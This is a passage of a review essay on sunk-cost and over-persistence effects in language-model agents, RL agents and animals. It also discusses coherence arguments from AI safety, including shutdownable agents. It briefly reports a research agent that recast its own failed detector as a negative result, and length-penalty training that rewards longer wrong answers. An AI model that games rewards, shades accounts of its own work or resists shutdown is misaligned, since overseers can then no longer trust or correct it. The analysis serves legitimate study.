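| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
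| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

All the differences except MiniMax's were statistically significant. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, is missing because its safety filters blocked the invented records. Newer models were not consistently better at switching, since Opus 5 switched less often than Haiku 4.5. Only Qwen3-Next failed to switch in most runs.

These results are good evidence that a record of work on a dead end can keep a model from changing direction, but weaker evidence of a sunk-cost effect. A forward-looking agent should learn from ten unsuccessful searches that it needs to look elsewhere. But the dead end leads to a named organization, and a model that mistakes that organization for the answer has no reason to keep searching. The record also contains names that the model may reuse in its next search. Either the mistake or the reuse of names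 would reduce switching even if the model gave no weight to past effort.

The amount of past work seems to matter less than a sunk-cost explanation would suggest. Xiao and Yu also tested histories of two and five searches. Qwen3-Next's switching had already dropped sharply after two searches, and the other models showed smaller decreases or none.

Xiao and Yu also gave models a summary of the same dead-end work, attributed either to the model itself or to a previous assistant. If sunk-cost effects depended on the model's own effort, models should switch less often when the work was described as theirs, but no model showed a detectable difference. Qwen3-Next tended to switch less when the work was attributed to another assistant, although this difference could be chance. The models seem to have responded to the content of the record rather than to who had done the work.

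In a further experiment, the models did the early work themselves. Xiao and Yu made the first five searches favor the dead end and let later searches work normally. Qwen3-Next reached a normal search in only 25 of 200 runs, and it switched in 24 of those. This suggests that it often stops early rather than repeatedly searching the dead end. But the 25 runs may be ones in which it was already treating its findings as doubtful, so the high switching rate could come from the same kind of selection as the attrition bias on the Restaurant Row task.

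### Filling a net with fish

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared people with models on a task that psychologists designed to study persistence. The player tries to fill as many nets as possible, and each net can hold only one kind of animal. In each round, the player sees how many crabs, octopuses and fish are on offer and chooses one kind. Choosing the kind already in the net adds to it, while choosing another empties the net first. The numbers on offer drift over time and sometimes jump.

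Suppose a full net holds 33 animals, the player's net contains 12 crabs, and every round offers 3 crabs or 7 fish. Filling the net with crabs takes 7 more rounds, while starting again with fish takes 5, so the player should give up the crabs. With 24 crabs in the net, finishing takes only 3 rounds, so the player should keep going. The crabs already in the net reduce the work that remains, so they are not a sunk cost.

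Molinaro and colleagues measured persistence by estimating how large the advantage of abandoning a net had to be before a player was equally likely to abandon it or continue. The optimal score is 0. A positive score means the player persists too long, and a negative score means the player gives up too soon. They ran each of five models 40 times. Four were general-purpose models from 2025, and the fifth was Centaur, which its developers had trained further on data from psychology experiments.

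| Player | Average persistence score | Average number of nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Not reported |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B did not differ significantly from people in persistence, but GPT-5 persisted more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched once in 10 of its 40 runs and never in the other 30. Molinaro and colleagues shuffled the order of the offers in every round, so Claude wasn't just choosing whichever came first.

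These scores measure over-persistence, whatever its cause. A sunk-cost effect would be a poor explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's over-persistence in particular, because each new net starts empty and switching animals between nets wastes nothing. If the model stayed with the same animal from one net to the next, as the small number of switches suggests, it was not protecting an investment. To test for a sunk-cost effect, an experimenter could compare nets that each hold 12 crabs, caught in either two good rounds or six poor ones, with the same offers and number of rounds remaining.

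### Repetition with nothing invested

Models also repeat choices when they could switch without penalty. In Molinaro and colleagues' main experiment, a model chose one of six potions each round and guessed its recipe, and it could change potions freely. At the least random output setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as in the previous round 97 percent of the time but guessed correctly only 6 percent of the time. No potion had more than 24 possible recipes, so trying one potion's recipes in turn and then repeating the correct one would have succeeded in at least 121 of the 144 rounds. The newer GPT-5.4, which played through the same kind of web page as the human participants, repeated its choice 84 percent of the time and guessed correctly 27 percent of the time.

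Other studies have found similar behavior. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that in 13 of them the model kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit feedback that those actions had failed. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models delegated tasks to either of two partners over 50 rounds. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse partner.

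Copying earlier entries in the record could explain much of this. A model trained to predict text learns that a run of similar entries usually continues, so a long list of rounds in which it chose fish makes it more likely to choose fish again. Copying would also explain why it didn't matter in the search experiment who had done the earlier work. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the same kind of record in the net task and still changed animals about as readily as people did.

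Gemini may have been imitating people instead. Molinaro and colleagues note that the human data were public, so the model may have trained on them. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models imitate people's preferences. It found that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen adopted a human preference for one currency over another, but less often when doing so cost them more. Imitation could therefore produce a sunk-cost effect when continuing has little downside, but not when the prompt makes clear that continuing is a bad idea, as in Bose's stories. However, Centaur was trained on psychology experiments and so should have been the best imitator, yet it gave up too soon.

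The best evidence that a model responds to past cost itself comes from Jev, but the project's closeness to completion may explain that result. An experimenter could test this more directly by giving a search agent the same record in every run and changing only the price of the earlier searches. Each search would have cost a cent in some runs and ten dollars in others, with the same budget left. Copying, recognition of the topic and belief in a wrong answer would affect all the runs about equally. If the agent changed direction less often after the expensive searches, past cost would be the most likely reason, unless the agent took the higher price as a sign of better results.

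### Research agents that persist or give up

In longer projects, agents can err by persisting or by giving up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents reran experiments and added checks but never abandoned their overall approach, even though their own reviews of the work were consistently negative. One agent failed to build a detector, argued that no such detector could exist, and wrote a paper about the negative result. The agents could have started over by handing the problem to fresh copies that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

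The agents' persistence looks like escalation of commitment, but each agent had to produce a paper and could not abstain. An agent with little time left may also do better to finish a weak paper than to start another. The study covered only two projects and had no comparison in which agents had invested less, so we can't tell whether past work made them persist.

*Agon* (2026), a report on an automated research system, describes the opposite problem. Its agents sometimes dropped an idea after one negative result, when a programming error was a more likely explanation than a bad idea. The report attributes this to agents never having learned how often first attempts fail. This account rests on the developers' observations rather than a controlled comparison, but the explanation is plausible if the agents trained mostly on shorter or easier tasks.

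## Agents trained under step and compute costs

Training can give an agent a direct reason to stop by charging it for every step, token or unit of computation. Suppose that success is worth S and each step costs c. A run of N steps then earns

R = zS − cN,

where z is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. If training works, the agent should continue only while

pS > cn,

where p is the chance that continuing leads to success and n is the average number of further steps. With S = 10, c = 0.1 and 20 steps to go, it should continue if its chance of success is above 20 percent. The steps it has already taken matter only if they reveal something about p or n.

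An agent with a sunk-cost bias will continue at a lower chance of success than an unbiased agent would. Suppose it has accumulated a cost of 2 after 20 steps. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, with a λ of 1/2, it treats quitting as a loss of 1, so it continues if its chance of success is at least 10 percent. If the cost of every step doubles, the biased agent needs a 20 percent chance and the unbiased agent needs 40 percent. Both quit sooner, so an agent that responds sensibly to a higher step cost may still have the bias. To detect it, an experimenter has to change the cost of the past steps alone.

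A step cost also cannot train an agent to stop if the agent cannot end its run. If every run lasts 50 steps, a step cost of c reduces the total reward by 50c whatever the agent does.

### An agent that could not quit

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Courage to Stop* that the sunk-cost fallacy is inherent in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to learn from reward. They use the term for the tendency to continue a run until it ends, even when it is going badly. They propose a rule that cuts such runs short during training.

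The rule relies on a network called the critic, which estimates Q, the expected sum of future rewards after a given action. At step i, the program compares the current estimate Qᵢ with Mᵢ, the median estimate at the same step in recent runs. It stops the run and starts a new one if

Qᵢ < ωᵢMᵢ.

The weight ωᵢ is the usual size of the critic's gradient at that step divided by its current size. A large gradient suggests that the critic still has much to learn from the situation. Suppose the median estimate is 40 and the current one is 30. With a typical gradient, ω is 1 and the run stops. If the gradient is twice its usual size, ω is 1/2, the threshold falls to 20 and the run continues. (When the median is negative, the rule uses 1/ω instead.)

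Liu and colleagues tested the stopping rule in mazes with long dead ends, where a point had to travel from the bottom left corner to the top right. They trained a standard agent and one with the rule for a million steps each. In the longer mazes, the standard agent's score stuck at about 60 out of 100, while the agent with the rule scored nearly as high as it did in the short maze. The standard agent also spent much of its time in dead ends.

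But the standard agent could choose only its velocity and had no action for stopping. Each run lasted 50 steps. Its input was its current position, so it had no information about how long it had been in a dead end or what it had done before. Its choice probabilities at a given position would have been the same whether it had taken a short or a long route there. Its persistence therefore cannot be evidence that past costs influenced it.

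A simpler explanation for the dead ends is that the reward depended on the point's distance from the target, so a dead end close to the target could give more reward than the first part of the correct route. The stopping rule helped because cutting runs short left more of the training budget for new ones, and because the agent learned from fewer repetitive experiences. It also improved learning on several simulated robot tasks. These are useful results about collecting training data, but the rule doesn't weigh past costs or correct any tendency the agent has to weigh them.

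### Foragers that pay in time

Foraging agents do choose when to leave a patch. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 12 agents in a simulated field with two patches. Each further step in a patch earned about 1 percent less than the one before, and entering one patch refilled the other. Traveling between patches took time and earned nothing. The distance between them varied from run to run but was fixed within each run.

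The agents learned to stay in a patch about 10 steps longer for each extra meter between patches. They also stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than is optimal under the marginal value theorem. Discounting explains at least part of this. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, a reward at the end of a 58-step journey counts for only 56 percent of its size, so an agent has reason to take a smaller reward now. Consistent with this, the agents that discounted future rewards less stayed closer to the optimal time. Kane and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their rats.

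The agents' longer stays, like those of Kacelnik's starlings in the field, could be a response to either the last journey or the next one, because the two were equally long. The agents had a memory, so a past journey could in principle have influenced them, and the experimenters could test this by moving a patch once during a run.

In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) used a similar task to compare two standard agents with one that learned to predict how its surroundings would change. They report that the predicting agent converged on lengths of stay consistent with the theorem, and conclude that foresight matters more than reward maximization alone. The agents' designs also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of prediction. If the conclusion is right, though, better forecasts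 would correct mistakes about when to leave without changing how an agent treats the past.

### Learning from longer examples

Agents can also learn by imitation when to stop, without a penalty for each step. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied terminal agents, language models that do tasks by typing commands into a computer. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 59,000 completed runs by a stronger model. Each copy saw only about the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of every run. They then gave each copy eight attempts at every task in a standard test.

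| Tokens kept from each run | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Fortran repair: successes (turns per run) | Text-editor task: successes (turns per run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 78 | 24 | 2 of 8 (10.5) | 4 of 8 (28.3) |
| 8K | 97 | 25 | 3 of 8 (15.5) | 5 of 8 (13.0) |
| 12K | 111 | 29 | 3 of 8 (11.6) | 1 of 8 (18.8) |
| 16K | 110 | 26 | 7 of 8 (12.9) | 3 of 8 (23.1) |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the 4K model gave up too early and the 16K model persisted too long. Successful runs were shortest at 12K, averaging 10.8 turns, compared with 12.7 at 16K. On a web-scraping task, the 4K model never recovered after encountering the error and sometimes dismissed it as acceptable. The 16K model could recover, but in some failed runs it wrote a working program and then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem.

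The shift is plausible but less consistent than this summary suggests. In the text-editor task, the 4K model had the longest runs. The averages of 10.8 and 12.7 turns cover only successful runs, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks the models solved. The 16K model was the only one of the four to solve a maze task that took it about 20 turns, and such successes raise its average without any wasted effort. Dang and colleagues treat differences of one or two successes in eight attempts as noise.

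The model may stop early because of how its training examples were cut. If the examples contain only the first 4K tokens of each run, the only endings they include are from runs that finished within 4K, so the model may learn that runs end early. The longer examples include more cases of continuing after something has gone wrong. Neither effect requires the model to track how many tokens it has used, and nobody varied that number while keeping the remaining task the same.

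Changing the training schedule also improved the results. When Dang and colleagues trained a model first at 8K tokens and then on all the suitable longer runs up to 16K, it succeeded 123 times instead of 110. Keeping only the 75 percent of those longer runs that the 8K model predicted best raised this to 126. Most of the gain therefore came from training in two stages rather than from selecting runs.

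### Charging for length

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers often want them to use fewer tokens. Some versions of the method described earlier, which scores each answer against others to the same question, divide each answer's credit by its length.

Suppose a wrong answer scores 0.5 below its group's average. If it has L tokens, training in effect gives it a reward of −0.5/L, which is −0.005 for 100 tokens and −0.0005 for 1,000. A model that is going to be wrong therefore does better to keep writing. For a right answer, the reward is positive and shrinks with length, so the model does better to stop. This could produce over-persistence on the questions a model fails, but it would not resemble a sunk-cost effect, because the incentive to continue weakens as the answer gets longer. Going from 100 to 200 tokens improves the reward for a wrong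 answer by 0.0025, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 improves it by less than 0.00005.

A length penalty can train an agent to prefer shorter wrong answers. Suppose four answers are all wrong, with lengths of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0005 per token. Their scores are −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, so the shortest answer is 0.15 above the average and training reinforces it. If the method also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, this advantage becomes 1.34, however small the penalty per token is.

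Giving up quickly is sensible if the model can't solve the question. But a model that succeeds one time in five will still get all four attempts in a group wrong about 41 percent of the time, and training on each such group pushes it to fail faster. Training on other groups will reinforce long attempts that succeed, so the net effect depends on the mix of questions. A developer who adds a small penalty to discourage waste could therefore end up with a model that quits too soon on hard but solvable problems.

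### Going back, starting over or giving up

Whether an agent should continue depends on what else it can do. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work, with its files and record restored and a note about what went wrong. They took 50 runs in which an agent had failed the same check five times in a row, and made two exact copies of each. One copy continued from where it was, and the other could go back. Both received a prompt to try a different approach. Continuing rescued 8 percent of the runs, and being able to go back rescued 30 percent.

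Both copies had the same past, so the comparison measures the benefit of an extra option. The agents that continued had no choice, so their failures, like those of the agent in the maze, are not evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

Starting over can also be worse than persisting. On a separate set of terminal tasks, agents succeeded 78.7 percent of the time when they continued after a failed check, 70.8 percent when they restarted with notes from earlier attempts, and 83.1 percent when they could go back. In one case, the agent lost completed repairs each time it restarted, and those repairs were not a sunk cost because they were still useful.

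A record of failed work may itself harm an agent's performance. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the files but left the abandoned attempt in the agent's record, success on their own tasks fell from 87.8 to 65.9 percent. This fits Xiao and Yu's finding that a record of a failed approach can keep a model from trying a different one. But the record then described files that no longer existed, which could have confused the agent.

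Agents rarely give up when they have the option. Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, added a controller, a second program that decided at set moments whether a terminal agent should continue, investigate, try to recover or abandon the task. Three kinds of controller could choose to abandon, but none did in the 189 runs they supervised. All 15 attempts at one task failed, including those without such a controller, and each ran until it hit a limit on time or money.

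This has two forward-looking explanations. An abandoned run counted as a failure, so a controller whose only goal was success had nothing to gain by quitting. The controllers may also have been unable to recognize a hopeless run. One of the controllers was Jev, the decision model in the sunk-cost questionnaire above. When Vats compared moments from failing and passing runs, Jev assigned the failing run the higher probability of abandonment only about 55 percent of the time, hardly better than chance.

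Instructions strongly affect whether an agent quits. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models tasks with ambiguous and potentially harmful requests in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34 percent of tasks when the prompt mentioned that it could, and 72 percent when the prompt told it to quit if it could not rule out harm. For GPT-5, the figures were 0.7 and 12 percent. The reason to quit in these tasks was risk rather than wasted effort, but the results suggest that an agent's reluctance to stop can depend heavily on how it interprets its instructions.

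### Predictions that could fail

The learning mechanisms lead to different predictions depending on what an agent can observe and how its training assigns credit. If an agent can stop, observes everything relevant to its future and has finished learning under a step cost, past step costs should not affect its decision, because the value it has learned does not include them. Training noise could leave a single agent with a small effect in either direction, so the prediction applies to the average over many agents that start from different random settings. A consistent tendency to continue after higher past step costs would refute it.

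When an agent has to judge its prospects from a record of its own steps, its response to past effort should depend on how effort related to success in its training tasks. If every task takes exactly 20 steps, each step brings success closer, so the agent should become more willing to continue. If half the tasks take fewer than 10 steps and the rest are impossible, it should quit soon after the tenth. An agent that became more persistent as it took more steps after both kinds of training would contradict this explanation.

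Ordinary reward learning should also give two equal rewards the same final value, however many steps came before them. A lasting preference for the one that took more steps would count against that prediction if the agent had received both rewards equally often and fully learned their values. However, an agent whose program measures each reward against a running average of recent payoffs should show the same preference, and removing the average should then remove it.

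Dividing credit by an answer's length softens the penalty for long failures, so it should produce over-persistence, with wrong answers becoming longer relative to right ones. If a developer trained two copies of a model that differed only in this division and their wrong answers were equally long, the effect would be too weak to matter in that setting.

### Three tests

The most direct test would bring an agent to the same state after either small or large penalties. The experimenter would force it to take the same 20 steps in every run, penalize it either 0.05 or 0.2 per step, and then let it choose between stopping and continuing. Forcing the early steps prevents attrition bias. The agent would have to see its total penalty, and the penalty per step would have to be unrelated to task difficulty during training, so that the agent could not infer one from the other.

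The choice should also be close. If continuing costs another 2 units and success brings a reward of 10, an unbiased agent needs a 20 percent chance of success to continue, whichever history it has. An agent with a λ of 0.1 would need 19 percent after the low-cost history and 16 percent after the high-cost one. Testing many chances of success around these values would reveal even this small bias, whereas a choice between a good project and a hopeless one would not.

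Xiao and Yu have come closest to running this test, but they varied the amount and content of the earlier work, not its cost. Prompted tests such as Bose's have varied past spending, but only as part of a story in the prompt.

A second test would check whether the agent develops a lasting preference for a signal that followed more work. The agent would learn about two signals in separate runs, one after 2 penalized steps and the other after 20. Both signals would lead to the same reward after the same further delay, and the agent would receive the reward equally often after each. The experimenter would then offer the two signals together, with no steps required for either. Under standard learning, the agent should have no preference. The experimenter would repeat the choice after more training, because a preference caused only by a difference in learning speed should fade.

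Researchers have run versions of this test on starlings and pigeons, and the starling results gave stronger support. The foraging experiments with trained agents did not include it, because both patches offered the same rewards at the same distance.

The third test would change how elapsed time relates to the time remaining. Suppose success is worth 10, each step costs 0.75, and every training task is equally likely to finish at any step from 1 to 20. At the start, an agent needs 10.5 steps on average, so the task is worth 10 − 7.9 = 2.1. After 10 steps without success, it needs only 5.5 more on average, and continuing is worth 5.9, so it should learn to persist more as time passes.

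The experimenter would then give every step the same 5 percent chance of success, regardless of how many came before. Each step would now earn 0.5 on average and cost 0.75, so the agent should quit at once. An agent that no longer learns would probably keep going, while one that still learns should eventually quit, provided it sometimes tries quitting. If the learning agent kept going even after its forecasts became accurate, an outdated association could not be the reason, and a preference about past costs would become a serious possibility.

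None of the studies by Wispinski, Fonseca, Dang, Zhuang, Vats, Bonagiri and their colleagues changed the meaning of elapsed time in this way. Dang and colleagues' models would be convenient to test because they were trained with different amounts of late persistence. If that persistence is a learned response to the length of the record, the 16K model should need more new experience than the 8K model before it quits.

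## Does strong selection produce forward-looking agents?

An agent that keeps spending resources on hopeless tasks earns less reward than one that quits them, so training on rewards should tend to remove the habit. Some AI safety researchers argue more generally that any process that selects strongly enough for good results will remove behavior that predictably wastes resources. They conclude that capable agents should come to act as if they maximize expected utility over outcomes, meaning the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability. Such an agent would be forward-looking, because how it reached its present situation would not affect its choices.

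The argument relies on what its supporters call coherence theorems. Shah rejects its conclusion in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* but explains the reasoning. An agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. Strong selection should favor the better strategy.

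### A price that rises halfway

Suppose a seller offers a project worth 10 for a payment of 4 now and 5 later. The agent expects to gain 1, so it pays the 4. The seller then raises the second payment to 12. Finishing would now cost 12 and bring in 10, so a forward-looking agent quits and loses 4. An agent with λ = 1 in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues counts quitting as a loss of 4 and continuing as a loss of only 2, so it pays the 12 and loses 4 + 12 − 10 = 6 in total.

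Always finishing is a dominated strategy here. Finishing only if the second payment is 10 or less gives the same result when the payment is within that limit and a better one when it is higher. A seller who knows that λ is 1 can set the second payment as high as 14, leaving the agent 8 worse off.

A seller can exploit the forward-looking agent too. If the second payment rises only to 9, this agent pays it because the project is still worth 10, and loses 3 overall. Ignoring past costs stops an agent from paying more than the project is now worth, but the agent needs a contract or some doubt about the seller to protect itself against broken promises.

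### A preference for finishing

The agent that paid 12 may not have made a mistake by its own standards. Suppose it counts money spent on an abandoned project as a second loss of the same size. It then assigns +1 to finishing at the original price, 0 to never starting, −6 to finishing at the higher price, and −8 to quitting. This ranking is consistent, and the agent chose the better of its two remaining options. Its utility is defined over trajectories instead of outcomes, which expected utility theory allows.

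AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point, which it credits to Shah, that coherence alone rules out no behavior. Whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other. So even if capable agents will be coherent, we can't predict from that whether they will pay the 12. To predict that they will quit, we must also assume that they value only money and finished projects. Theorems about consistency can't establish that assumption, because it is about what selection or training makes agents want.

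*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says that it overlooks a connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is still a pressure toward consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. This is a weaker claim than a theorem, and the strength of the pressure has to be measured.

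The claim also becomes testable if we look at several of an agent's choices and limit what its utility can depend on. Suppose the agent knows from the start that the price will rise to 12 with probability q. If it really dislikes abandoning projects as much as the ranking above implies, it knows that it would pay the 12, so it should start only if

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−6) > 0,

or q < 1/7. A forward-looking agent would lose only 4 after a price rise, so it should start if q < 1/5. At q = 1/6, the first agent should refuse the project and the second should accept it. An agent that accepts and then pays the 12 whenever the price rises loses 1/6 of a unit per project on average. A simple preference for finishing can't justify that, because by that preference the agent should never have started. Its behavior is like that of the optimistic car seller, who does not foresee the bias.

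### Using the past to avoid waste

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. One reply is that this depends on a narrow definition of a coherence theorem, and that the looser usage of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent supporter of the argument, is preferable. Yudkowsky uses the term for theorems that link avoiding some kind of self-defeating behavior to some kind of consistency. Another reply is that Thornley needs a more compelling case against completeness, the assumption that an agent comparing two options always either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

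An agent with incomplete preferences may need to remember its past to avoid making itself worse off. Suppose it prefers a good apple to a bruised one but cannot rank either against a pear. It might swap the good apple for the pear, then the pear for the bruised apple, and end up with something worse than it started with. It can prevent this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. It will then refuse to swap the pear for the bruised apple if it once had the good one, but may accept the same swap if it did not. This dependence on history prevents waste, and it isn't a sunk-cost effect because the agent has not spent anything.

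Designers might also want an agent to care about more than final outcomes. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer earning 5 to earning 3 in a run of ten steps, but would have no preference between a run of ten steps and one of twenty. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, it would maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, and argues that it would be useful and would not resist shutdown. If this is right, an agent can be capable without having complete preferences over outcomes.

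### What animals add

Animals seem to provide evidence against the argument. Selection has acted on them for hundreds of millions of years, and many regularly go short of food, so waste should matter. Yet starlings, locusts and fish all prefer food sources they first found when hungry, and starlings will even wait longer for the same food from those sources. If such strong selection hasn't removed this history-dependent valuation, we can't assume that training will.

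Experimenters usually test animals outside the conditions in which their habits evolved, which may explain some bad decisions. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) discusses this explanation and the possibility that researchers have misjudged what is optimal because their settings are too simple. It illustrates the first explanation with the matching law, which says that animals divide their choices between options in proportion to the rewards they get from each, even when another division would bring more reward.

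Matching can result from taking too little account of the past. Suppose one patch always gives 2 units of food per visit, while another gives 6 minus 4 times the share of recent visits that the animal has made there. An animal that always chooses the patch that will give more on the next visit will end up making all its visits to the second patch and getting only 2 units each time. If it took into account how its past visits reduce what the second patch gives, it could divide its visits equally and average 3. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* reports a more general result, that a learner will end up matching if it tries to maximize reward but ignores how its past choices affect the reward it can expect.

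Researchers may also be wrong to expect optimal choices to be independent of the past. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, gives the example of the successive contrast effect, in which an animal responds differently to the same conditions depending on whether things were better or worse before. If conditions fluctuate in a pattern the animal does not yet know, earlier conditions help it predict later ones. Experiments have found the effect in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that such biases should be strongest in species whose food is clumped and short-lived, such as fruit or nectar, and weaker in grazers.

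Choices that look inconsistent may come from a good rule. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that a forager maximizing its rate of gain can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the options available now may be evidence of what will be available later. The axioms of rational choice could still hold if they are applied to a single choice between whole decision rules. This defends the animals in much the same way that defining utility over trajectories defends the agent that paid 12. It also makes the claim that selection produces coherence just as hard to refute.

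Greater intelligence does not guarantee better choices either. If one option pays off 70 percent of the time and the other the remaining 30 percent, always choosing the first wins 70 percent of the time, while choosing each as often as it pays off wins only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, note that many species stick to the better option while people tend to match the frequencies. To investigate this, they simulated the evolution of artificial animals whose fitness depended on predicting the next item in a repeating sequence. People may likewise do badly at the choice task because they look for patterns in a random sequence, a habit that helps when a pattern exists.

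Animal studies provide fairly good evidence that, even under strong selection, how much an animal values an option can still depend partly on the animal's past. They are much weaker evidence for the sunk-cost effect itself, because attrition, learned signs of progress and effects on future breeding can explain most of the apparent cases.

### Are smarter agents more coherent?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) surveyed 14 colleagues to test whether intelligence and coherence go together. Four listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, with one person doing two of these jobs. Among living creatures, organizations and models, the raters judged the more intelligent entities less coherent. They also judged models far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence.

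The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that people may find the goals of clever animals harder to understand, so that a crow looks less coherent than a sea anemone even if it isn't. The question defined coherence in several ways, including how well a single utility function explains an entity's behavior and how well the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that these definitions mix at least two ideas. An agent that always finishes what it starts shows the difference, because a single utility function over trajectories explains its behavior perfectly even when it undermines itself by wasting most of its money.

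Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the error of its average answer and variance is the scatter around that average. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors come entirely from scatter scores 1.

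Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on multiple-choice questions, safety questionnaires and 500 software repair tasks. Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. When the researchers split the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was much more incoherent but about equally accurate, so question difficulty does not fully explain the rise. Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

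In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. They started each model from 4,096 positions and let it take 2,048 steps. Larger models ended closer to the target, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

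These results count against the idea that larger models automatically become more consistent, but the measure has an odd property. If a model passes a software test with probability m, its error is 1 − m and its variance is m(1 − m), so its incoherence on that test is

m(1 − m)/(1 − m) = m.

A model that passes a test in 27 of 30 runs has an incoherence of 0.9 on that test, and one that passes in 3 has an incoherence of 0.1. A model that used to fail a test every time therefore becomes more incoherent, by definition, when it starts to pass. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a related objection, that a rock would count as extremely coherent.

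The measure also cannot detect a sunk-cost effect. An agent that pays the 12 every time has no variance, so it would score 0, while a forward-looking agent with unreliable forecasts could score close to 1. In the experiment with step-by-step movement, each model saw only its current position, so giving weight to past costs could not have caused its growing incoherence.

### Selection and training compared

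Selection and training also favor different behavior because they optimize different things. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* argues that behavior can be irrational for an individual but not for the population. Suppose insects that live for one year can lay their eggs in a valley or on a hill. In three years out of four, valley eggs produce 3 surviving young per parent and hill eggs produce none. In the remaining years, the reverse happens. An insect maximizes its expected number of young by always choosing the valley, but a lineage in which every insect does so dies out in the first bad year. A lineage grows fastest, by about 71 percent a year in the long run, when each insect chooses the valley with a probability of 3/4.

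Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward over many separate runs, and one bad run does not destroy the others. With the same payoffs, it would favor the valley every time. It therefore pushes more directly than selection toward maximizing expected payoff, at least for the payoff the designer defined. If the designer counts every abandoned run as a failure, as Vats did when testing controllers, training on that score may teach an agent to finish projects it should quit.

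Genes also influence behavior less directly than training does. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, Rolls (2023) argues that genes define goals and leave animals free to choose actions that achieve them. An animal then learns from rewards, such as the relief of hunger, that only roughly reflect its reproductive success. Because of this gap between reward and reproductive success, remembered hunger can distort its choices. In reinforcement learning, the reward the designer wants to maximize changes the probabilities of the agent's actions, so there is no such gap during training. The process is still not perfectly direct, because these methods often use outdated data and train several interacting models at once, as Sohl-Dickstein points out.

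A language-model agent can keep a record of every price and promise, so it has less need than a forgetful investor to use past spending as a clue to a project's value. But the record can also show what the agent has already spent, which makes a sunk-cost effect possible.

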